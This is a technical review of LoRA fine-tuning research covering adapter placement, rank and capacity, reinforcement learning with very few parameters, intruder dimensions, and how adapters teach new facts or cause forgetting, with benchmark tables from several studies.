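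A reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen3-1.7B compared adapters that were closer in size. Accuracy started at 65.5%. Adapters on V, O and down (6.9 million parameters) raised it to 74.5%, adapters on Q, K and V (7.2 million) raised it to 72.1%, and MLP-only adapters (11.0 million) raised it to 73.6%.

These results mostly match what Thinking Machines found about the MLPs. They also suggest that V and O are more useful to adapt than Q and K, as one would expect if a small rank budget has more effect in the matrices that determine what attention copies. But none of these runs adapted V and O without an MLP matrix, so we can't tell how well adapting V and O alone would work.

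### One adapter in one early MLP layer

In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of adapters much further. Their method, DomLoRA, puts a single rank-64 adapter on one down matrix and leaves the rest of the model frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adapter has 1.2 million parameters, 0.7% of the 167.8 million needed to adapt every matrix at the same rank.

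To choose the matrix, the method first runs the model on 32 training examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each weight matrix. It averages the squared sizes of these gradients to get a sensitivity S. It then estimates how strong a gradient a new adapter on that matrix would receive at the start of training:

PAGE = (α/r)² × r/(3 d_in) × S

PAGE stands for projected adapter gradient energy, and d_in is the number of inputs to the matrix. The method selects the down matrix with the highest value, which takes about two minutes on one GPU. It selected the matrix in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting layers from zero. The choice was the same for general instructions, mathematics, code and conversation.

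In Qwen3-8B, one of 252 matrices accounted for 15 to 18% of the total PAGE. Zhang and colleagues trace this concentration to the two factors that are multiplied to give a matrix's gradient: its input and the error signal coming back from later layers. In both models, a single neuron carried over 90% of the squared size of the chosen matrix's input. The error signal was also far stronger in early layers, falling by a factor of 940 between the first and last layers of Llama. The researchers don't know why the two conditions coincide at layer 6 in one model and layer 1 in the other.

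These measurements partially test the gradient-kernel account, because PAGE is essentially one matrix's contribution to the kernel's diagonal terms, K(i, i), when LoRA training starts. They suggest that the number of weights is a poor guide to a matrix's influence. In Llama, the V matrix in layer 0 had 58% as much PAGE as the top down-projection matrix, with one-fourteenth as many weights. Part of the reason is that PAGE is divided by d_in, which lowers the down-projection matrix's value because it has many inputs. Without that division, the figure would be about 17%, still more than twice what the number of weights would suggest.

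After general instruction training, DomLoRA had a higher average score than adapters on every matrix. These are the results for Llama, averaged over three training runs for both kinds of adapter:

| Benchmark | Before training | Adapters on every matrix | DomLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.4 | 41.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 85.3 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| TyDiQA (finding answers in a text) | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
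| Average of all six benchmarks | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |

On average, the model performed worse with ordinary adapters than with no further training. Meta had already trained it to follow instructions, so training on another public instruction dataset may have added little while disrupting what the model had already learned. DomLoRA avoided most of the damage but improved less on TyDiQA, where ordinary adapters gained the most. On Qwen3-8B, the averages were closer, at 67.7 before adapter training, 67.4 with ordinary adapters and 68.6 with DomLoRA.

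Specialized training gives a better test of learning. After math training, both methods raised Llama's score on the harder MATH-500 problems from 43.2 to about 48. After code training, both raised its HumanEval score from 56.7 to 65.9. So on at least some tasks, the model can learn as much with a single adapter of 1.2 million parameters as with adapters everywhere. DomLoRA's lead in the overall average came mainly from GSM8K and a conversation benchmark, where ordinary adapters had again lowered the model's score.

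It is less clear that this matrix is special. Zhang and colleagues tried four other single matrices in Llama, three V matrices and one O matrix, and scores were generally lower where PAGE was lower. But none of the four was an MLP matrix, so the down matrix in layer 2 or layer 3 might have worked just as well. In the same experiment, an attention-only adapter across all layers scored 60.2 and an MLP-only adapter across all layers scored 60.1, which conflicts with the Thinking Machines result on nearly the same model.

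### Hybrid models

Hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, or run the two side by side. A recurrent layer carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of attending to every earlier token. State-space models are one family of recurrent layers.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, tested adapters on two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers in sequence, each followed by an MLP. Falcon-H1-0.5B has an attention branch and a recurrent branch in each of its 36 blocks and adds their outputs. Attention holds only 4.4% of the weights in the first model and 6.4% in the second. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 examples of math, code or conversation. After math training, accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

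| Adapted parts | Qwen3.5-0.8B: parameters | Accuracy | Falcon-H1-0.5B: parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% | – | 38.3% |
| Attention | 1.1 million | 39.8% | 2.2 million | 55.5% |
| MLPs | 5.3 million | 38.3% | 5.3 million | 50.8% |
| Recurrent layers | 4.4 million | 14.8% | 2.5 million | 46.9% |
| Attention and MLPs | 6.4 million | 14.8% | 7.5 million | 49.2% |
| All of them | 10.8 million | 37.5% | 11.5 million | 50.4% |

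Attention-only adapters ranked first in both models, with 5 to 10 times fewer parameters than adapters on every component. The gradient-kernel account predicts nearly the opposite, since attention is the smallest component.

However, the lead over MLP-only adapters is uncertain. The test used at most 256 problems, so the 1.5-point lead on Qwen amounts to at most four problems, and each condition had only one training run. In a similar comparison on Falcon, after conversation training, attention-only adapters beat adapters on everything by 5.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.2 to 12.9) included zero. Given these results, it is fair to call attention-only adapters competitive with far fewer parameters, but not yet better.

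The collapse to 14.8% is much too large to be noise in the test. Borobia and colleagues argue that in a sequential model, changing the recurrent layers disturbs the input to everything after them, while in a parallel model the attention branch still receives its original input. That is true within one block of Falcon, but the residual stream still carries the change into all later blocks. Oddly, attention and MLP adapters in Qwen each helped on their own but did great harm together. The researchers suggest that the two updates conflict when the recurrent layers are frozen. The harm appeared after all three kinds of training, but always with the same random seed and learning rate.

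The collapse did not occur when *Auto-Features* (2026) trained adapters on a larger related hybrid, Qwen3.5-4B, to recognize car features in text. Adapting the attention layers and MLPs gave 64.49%, and adapting the recurrent layers as well gave 64.54%. The collapse may therefore depend on the model's size, the task or the training settings, and is probably not a general property of sequential hybrids.

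Borobia and colleagues also report that attention-only adapters caused the least forgetting. After conversation training, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 29.7% to 25.8% with attention-only adapters, but to 14.5% with MLP-only adapters. After code training, Falcon's math score stayed about the same with attention-only adapters but fell by 6 points with MLP-only adapters. However, Qwen's math score after code training was slightly higher with MLP-only adapters (20.3%) than with attention-only ones (18.4%). The attention adapters were also two to five times smaller, and smaller adapters might cause less forgetting regardless of which layers they modify.

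### Why the studies disagree

The four recent studies that compared attention-only with MLP-only adapters differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Learning rate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tuned for each placement | Log loss, reward | MLPs clearly better |
| Hayou and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B and 1.7B | Tuned for each placement | Math accuracy | MLPs better than Q, K and V by about 5 points |
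| Borobia and colleagues | Two hybrids under 1B | Same for all | Math accuracy | Attention better by 1.5 and 4.7 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same for all | Average of seven benchmarks | Tie |

Adapters in the MLP layers did better than those in the attention layers when researchers tuned the learning rate for each placement, but not when they used a single rate. Four studies are too few to prove that tuning caused this difference, but there is a plausible explanation. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the same rate, an adapter on more or larger matrices changes the model more. Fomenko and colleagues found that adapters on only a few matrices needed higher learning rates. With a shared rate, small adapters therefore change the model less than large ones, which is an advantage if that rate is too high for the large ones.

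Both studies that used the same learning rate for all adapters show signs that it was too high for the large ones. Adapters on every matrix damaged skills the models already had, and Zhang and colleagues found that even DomLoRA's average score dropped from 62.8 to 56.4 at ten times the usual rate. They tested other rates only for DomLoRA, so we don't know whether ordinary adapters would have caught up at a lower one.

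The choice of measure probably matters as much. Log loss on the training task measures how much a model has learned, while an average over many benchmarks also depends on how much it has kept of what it already knew. In Hayou and colleagues' runs, adapters on all seven matrices reached the lowest training loss on both Qwen3 models but not the highest accuracy. MLP adapters could thus learn new material better and still tie with attention adapters on a broad average.

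In both studies where attention did well, the MLP adapters had more parameters, so the attention adapters' success can't be explained by a larger adapter size. Architecture may explain some of the hybrid results, but not the tie on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as the model on which Thinking Machines found a clear gap.

When a dense transformer must be taught a lot, the evidence favors adapting the MLPs, and probably also the attention layers' V and O matrices if the adapter can be larger. For a small adjustment to a model that is already well trained, an adapter that modifies far fewer components may work as well and do less damage. Attention-only adapters are one option, but DomLoRA's results suggest that adapting a single early MLP matrix can work at least as well.

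## How much can an adapter of a given rank hold?

A low-rank adapter can run out of capacity for new information when a model learns from sample answers. Reinforcement learning seems to need far less capacity. In one experiment, training 13 parameters gave a model much of the improvement in math that full fine-tuning would have.

### Where low ranks fall behind

Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, using two sets of sample answers, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Each run went through the data once, and they tried a range of learning rates at every rank. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first, but then their loss began to fall more slowly, and this generally happened sooner at lower ranks.

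An adapter that had fallen behind kept improving, but it needed more steps for each improvement than it would have at a higher rank.

LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning even when it has enough capacity. This happened in training on 10,000 reasoning examples when the batch size was large, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines thinks the likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

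### Estimating the rank a dataset needs

We can estimate the rank an adapter needs by comparing the information in a dataset with how much the adapter can store. Suppose the dataset has 10 million tokens of answers and each token carries about 1 bit that the model doesn't already know. Earlier research found neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Each unit of rank adds 2.62 million parameters when all seven matrices in every block of Llama-3.1-8B have adapters.

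| Rank | Parameters | Capacity | Capacity ÷ 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million bits | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 million | 10.5 million bits | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 million | 21.0 million bits | 2.1 |
| 8 | 21.0 million | 41.9 million bits | 4.2 |

Rank 1 looks too small, and rank 8 looks more than large enough, but both figures behind the table are rough bounds. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained networks on artificial datasets with a known amount of information until the networks could store no more. An adapter that sees its data only once will probably store less.

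The figure of 1 bit per token comes from the typical loss of language models, about 0.69 nats. Adding up the loss over the first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it word for word. A model that only has to learn how to answer similar questions needs fewer bits. So the estimate overstates both what the adapter can hold and what it has to hold, and we don't know how much the two errors cancel out.

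The estimate did quite well in an experiment by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models. The task was to write clinical notes, with about 1,000 output tokens per example. At 30,000 examples, or about 30 million output tokens, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning while rank 8 kept up. For a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B, the table would also put the boundary between ranks 4 and 8. The match could be luck, since clinical notes may contain well under 1 new bit per token.

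The capacity estimate was less accurate for the 73 million tokens of programming exercises that Biderman and colleagues used to train Llama-2-7B. By the same arithmetic, a rank-64 adapter on that model can hold about 320 million bits. Yet after four passes through the data, the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 49.8% at rank 256. On a larger math dataset of 103 million tokens, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, scoring 62.4% on GSM8K compared with 64.2%.

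Biderman and colleagues suggest that math problems written in English are closer to what the model saw in pretraining. The math dataset also consists of reworded versions of a smaller set of problems, so each token probably adds less new information. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to learn.

### Low loss can hide failed recall

Exact memorization is easier to measure because the required output is known in full. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce texts word for word. They used a long document, replaced anywhere from none to all of its tokens with random ones, and varied the adapter's rank r and the text's length ℓ in tokens. They also tested lists of names and phone numbers. The results fit a formula they call the Parametric Memory Law:

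ΔL = C r^α ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is the reduction in average loss per token. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the results, and this α is not LoRA's scaling constant. If each parameter stored a fixed number of bits, the total reduction ℓ × ΔL would be proportional to r, so α and β would both be 1 and b would be 0. To get the same ΔL on a longer text, the rank has to grow in proportion to ℓ^(β/α). For example, if β were twice α, a text twice as long would need four times the rank.

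The formula accounted for over 98% of the variation in ΔL for both models. On Llama, its average error was 1.4 to 2.8% when the constants were fitted separately for each share of random tokens, and 7.1% when one set of constants was fitted to all the documents. A formula with four constants will tend to match the results it was fitted to, so a test on new ranks and lengths would be more convincing. Xu and colleagues also left out runs with a final loss of 0.69 nats or less, so the formula describes how loss falls before a text is mostly memorized and doesn't give the most an adapter can hold.

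The cutoff of 0.69 is approximately ln 2, the loss in nats when the correct token has a probability of 0.5. Greedy decoding always outputs the most likely token, so it is certain to output the correct one if that token's probability is above 0.5. It can also output the correct token at a lower probability, for example 0.4 when two other tokens each have 0.3, but this isn't guaranteed.

This threshold applies to each token separately, so a low average loss can be misleading. If 99 tokens in a 100-token text have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.3, the average loss is only 0.022 nats. But if another token has a probability of 0.6 at the position of the 0.3 token, the model will get that position wrong. It then continues from a text that contains an error, and the rest may go wrong too. Xu and colleagues found many runs with an average loss near zero in which hardly any tokens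 came out right. For Qwen on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of the first errors.

Some of these tokens stayed below a probability of 0.5 even as the rank increased. Changing the training objective helped much more. Training only on tokens whose loss was still above 0.693 nats (a probability below 0.5) let a rank-64 adapter on Qwen reproduce 91.1% of the tokens in random texts. Ordinary training reached 40.2% at the same rank and only 47.7% at rank 256. The training method can therefore limit how much an adapter appears to hold.

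### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the correct ones. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on two sets of math problems, and a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning, within the noise. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. The team had predicted this from how little information each answer provides.

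In a policy gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the training signal from one answer is

G = A ∇ log p(answer)

where ∇ log p(answer) is the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely. The advantage A is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that problem. The model could compute the direction without a grader, so everything it learns about what the grader wants has to come through the single number A. If A can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is about 1 bit when answers are simply right or wrong.

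In its run on the MATH dataset, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives the adapter at most 320,000 bits to store. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits.

The argument has several limits:

- It may apply only to policy gradient methods. A method that also trains a model to predict what it will observe could learn far more from each attempt.
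- One bit per answer is a maximum. If the model never solves a problem, every reward is the same, A is always zero and the model learns nothing.
- Having room for the information doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution at that rank.

### Reasoning with 13 parameters

The maximum is very loose. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which needs far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter. For each weight matrix, it trains only how to strengthen or mix the two directions that the matrix already amplifies most. Fixed random matrices turn a few trained numbers into these adjustments, and many weight matrices share the same numbers.

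Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters can hold 208 bits. The training run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem each time, so it provided up to 90,000 bits, one per answer. Most of the improvement apparently required only a tiny fraction of them.

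Supervised training on written solutions did much worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution doesn't show which features matter, so the adapter has to use capacity on the wording as well as the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, wording that doesn't affect correctness appears about equally often in good and bad answers, so its influence cancels out over many samples.

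As Morris and colleagues suggest, the model probably already had the mathematical knowledge, and training 13 parameters had to change only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Part of the gain on GSM8K may also come from the answer format, because the untrained model already scored 88.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. The harder benchmarks are better evidence that training changed something useful. After training on difficult math problems, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

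Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave them less to learn. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its smaller math experiments for this reason. All of Morris and colleagues' results are on mathematics, so we don't know whether they extend to other subjects.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter on the attention projections to match the token probabilities of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. With just 100 training problems, the adapter matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs of models. The paper concludes that the adapter captured the whole change in the model's output distribution, but equal accuracy on two benchmarks is a much weaker result.

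### Failures at low and high rank

Other studies found that small adapters do limit reinforcement learning. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for less than a day on one GPU. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed, while rank-256 adapters greatly improved general-purpose models. Because training was so short, the higher rank may have helped the models learn faster rather than store more.

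Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 kinds of adapter on models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1. They concluded that rank-1 adapters and other very small ones can't support complex reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.5% on six math benchmarks before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning and 42.5% after training with rank-32 LoRA. IA³, which trains only a few scaling vectors, lowered the average to 22.3%.

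A badly suited learning rate is a more likely cause of that drop than a lack of capacity, since the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method. A lack of capacity is hard to defend as the explanation because an adapter's update can always be zero, so an adapter with too little capacity should leave the model roughly where it started.

An adapter can also fail to learn when its rank is high. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems with the same recipe at eight ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4 and 73.1% at rank 64. It collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and to 2.3% at rank 256, where the adapter has 256 times the capacity it has at rank 1. Thinking Machines found no such collapse on the same model with the wider DeepMath set, after choosing the best learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the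 difference to a combination of training choices, including batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule.

### What rank does full fine-tuning use?

Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, so one might expect the rank of its updates to show how much rank a task really needs. To measure it, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

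M = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the vᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the i-th piece. If a few pieces are much stronger than the rest, the matrix is close to low rank.

Biderman and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and subtracted the original weights from the result. They counted the pieces needed to account for 90% of the sum of the σᵢ². Even after 0.25 billion tokens, the number was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with more training. It was higher in the MLP layers than in attention, and lower in the first and last blocks than in the middle ones.

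Learning the code may not have required such a high rank. Biderman and colleagues note that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values, so full fine-tuning may make a useful low-rank change along with thousands of small changes that hardly matter. They also point out that reproducing an update accurately can take a higher rank than performing the task. They analyzed only continued pretraining on code, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of instructions might produce updates of lower rank.

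In this case, though, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning. At rank 256, the best adapter solved 22.4% of the HumanEval problems after 20 billion tokens, about as many as full fine-tuning solved after 4 billion (21.8%). Full fine-tuning eventually reached 26.3%.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently, even when they perform equally well on a task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the strongest singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing vectors. LoRA often added new ones unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers named intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

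A vector can be unlike all of the original ones even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector made of equal parts of all 4,096 original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256 and were gone at rank 2,048. They seem to cause forgetting while contributing little to the task. In a rank-256 adapter trained on math, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, and forgetting fell by a third. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but not at high learning rates or after training on several tasks in a row.

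The difference comes from how concentrated an update is. An update with a total size of 10 has a strength of 10 if it lies in one direction, but only 10/√400 = 0.5 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 400 perpendicular ones. A weak change in a direction only tilts the existing singular vectors, while a strong enough one creates a new singular vector that ranks near the top by singular value.

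Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong is strong enough. If a developer multiplies a trained adapter by s, they predict that an intruder will appear in a given matrix once s exceeds

s* = θ / (γ σ₁(BA))

where θ depends only on the original matrix's singular values, γ is LoRA's multiplier α/r, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. An s* below 1 means that the adapter already creates an intruder at normal strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula ranked the two correctly 89% of the time. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

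Rank alone doesn't determine whether an adapted matrix has intruders. With rank-256 adapters trained on math, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had them, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B.

### What rank reveals about a behavior

If a k-bit adapter is enough to produce a behavior, the frozen model and those k bits together specify that behavior, given the fixed procedure for applying the adapter. So k is an upper limit on the information the model lacked, but it doesn't limit how complex the behavior can be. A few words can make a bilingual model answer in French, but only because it can already produce French. Similarly, 208 bits can improve a model's performance in mathematics without containing any mathematics, and a rank-1 adapter that makes a model refuse requests may rely on a representation of harm that the model already has.

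Rank is also a crude measure of an adapter's size. Rank 1 on all seven matrices in each block of a 32-block model provides 224 rank-1 updates, while rank 1 on a single matrix provides one. TinyLoRA's updates can have rank 2 in every matrix even though 13 numbers control them all. To compare how much adapter capacity two behaviors require, one would need the same model and target modules, and well-tuned training for each.

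The lowest rank that works in an experiment may not be the lowest a behavior needs, because better training might succeed at a lower rank. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, which takes very little information to state. With ordinary training at rank 1, the model correctly answered 83% of the training examples and 19% of new ones. At rank 16, it correctly answered all of the training examples but still only 41% of new ones. Changing the training objective at rank 1 raised accuracy on new examples to 34%, close to the 38% that ordinary training reached at rank 2.

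## Can an adapter teach a model new facts, and does it matter where it sits?

Adapters can teach a model thousands of new facts, and the model generally learns more of them when the adapter is in the MLP layers than when it is in the attention layers. In the most extreme comparison, training all of a small model's attention weights taught it 1% of 8,000 new facts, while training its MLPs taught it 94%. But attention layers have stored facts in other experiments, so the difference may mostly be in how fast the two kinds of layers learn.

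### MLPs as key-value stores

We can write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and dᵢ is the matching column of the down matrix. Each neuron works like an entry in a key-value store, where the key is the set of inputs that activate the neuron and the value is the fixed vector it then adds to the residual stream. For example, a group of neurons that respond to "Eiffel Tower" could add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely.

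ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits facts on this basis. It treats one down matrix W as a memory that maps a key k, the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, to a value. To replace that value with a new one, v, it changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk) aᵀ

where a is a vector with a·k = 1. This condition guarantees that W′k = v. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 adapter on a single down matrix, but ROME computes it from a formula once it has found a suitable v.

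The choice of a determines how much an edit changes other facts. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8). With a = (1, 0), an edit to the Eiffel Tower changes the output for the Louvre 60% as much as the output for the Eiffel Tower. With a = (1, −0.75), the edit doesn't change the output for the Louvre, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. ROME uses statistics about the keys of many other subjects to find an a that changes their outputs as little as possible.

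### Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model could no longer give the answer. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. If restoring certain layers brings most of it back, those layers presumably carry the fact.

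Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps predict which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, repeating the edit at each of nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between how strongly tracing linked the fact to that layer and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

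These percentages may understate the value of tracing. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the high success rate also shows that an edit can override a fact from a layer where tracing shows little sign of it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit only has to outweigh the old answer, whichever layers that comes from.

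Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. However, they traced and edited only MLP layers, so we can't tell from their work whether editing attention layers would work as well.

### Training attention or MLPs on 16,000 facts

Kaplan and colleagues compared the two directly. They trained different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is written in. This was the models' accuracy afterward:

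| Trained weights | Unknown facts | Known facts, in training | Known facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.6% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| K | 0.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| V | 0.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| O | 0.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| All attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Down | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Gate and up | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All MLP | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
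| Everything, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training taught the model to answer in the right format but taught it hardly any new facts. The 1% score on unknown facts is low partly because the model had always got these facts wrong, so repeating its old guesses would score about zero.

The last row shows that fine-tuning alone did little harm to existing knowledge. When the researchers trained the whole model on all 16,000 facts, it learned the format within one or two passes. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the model had known less firmly, from about 64% to 43%.

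Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, not on which weights change. The table mostly supports this, but training only Q or V taught the model almost none of the new facts and still left it with lower held-out accuracy than training only the down matrices, which taught it 9% of them.

The number of weights trained is a serious confound here. The model's MLPs have 7.5 times as many weights as its attention layers, according to its published dimensions. The share of unknown facts learned rises down the table almost exactly in step with the number of weights trained. Even the gap between the down projection (9%) and the gate and up projections (24%) fits, since gate and up together have twice as many weights as down.

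Another result in the paper suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. A rank-16 adapter on all modules learned about 95% of the unknown facts at the same learning rate. If it covered the usual seven matrices in each block, it had about 18 million parameters, while the attention layers have 154 million weights. The attention layers clearly had enough weights to store 8,000 short answers, so something about their function or the training must have limited how much they learned.

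The learning rate is one possible explanation. The team used the same rate for every row of the table, and a rate that suits the whole model may be too low for attention alone. The result also may not hold for larger models. In an appendix on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention matrices together no longer prevented forgetting, because the model could still learn enough new facts to cause it. Only training a single projection, such as K, V or O, still prevented forgetting. They give no figures for this, although it contradicts their main result for the small model.

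### Why new facts damage old ones

To find out what causes the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them, up to a million at a time. Learning a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 when one piece of each name was random, 3.8 when two pieces were, and 2.1 for codes.

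If the model were running out of room, a million codes should have done as much damage as a million names. The researchers think the cause is overlap between keys, as in the Louvre example. In their simplified account, a training step on a new fact changes the model's memory by

ΔW = η (u − ū) kᵀ

where k is the new subject's key, u is the output direction of the correct answer, ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts, and η is the learning rate. For another subject with key k′, the output changes in proportion to k·k′. Unlike ROME, ordinary training does nothing to cancel this overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly.

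In this account, W stands for the behavior of the whole network, not any particular matrix. The account explains why new facts damage similar old ones, but not why MLPs would learn facts faster than attention does.

It suggests a better remedy than freezing the MLPs. The team saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then trained on everything with a penalty for departing from that copy's output probabilities. The model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts and kept 90.8% accuracy on held-out facts. The best adapter, at rank 64, learned slightly more (94.8%) but kept only 83.4% accuracy. So changing the training objective worked better than limiting the update's rank for adding facts without losing others.

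Freezing the MLPs makes more sense when the training data contain facts that the model doesn't need to learn. The researchers tested this on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset, which mentions facts only in passing. A judge model compared the trained models' answers to 200 instructions with reference answers:

| Training | Preferred by the judge | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
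| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Everything | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |
| Everything, with the penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% |

Attention-only training gave about 70% of the usual improvement in answer quality and the best accuracy on facts. Its disadvantage in answer quality is uncertain, because the 3.3-point gap amounts to about seven instructions and the untrained model's score varied by two points between runs. The comparison also used the fourth pass through the data, which the team had picked for the other two methods. Attention-only training had reached 50.3% after its second pass.

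### Forgetting that is really a change of habit

A model can also lose accuracy without losing knowledge. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained models that take images as well as text. Two members of the team also worked on the Kaplan study. They taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in turn, including identifying birds, counting objects and reading clocks, and measured what happened to its scores on eight other benchmarks. The figures are percentage points, averaged over three orders of the skills:

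| Trained weights | Gain on each new skill | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| All MLP | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| All attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Q, K and V | +14.9 | +0.2 |

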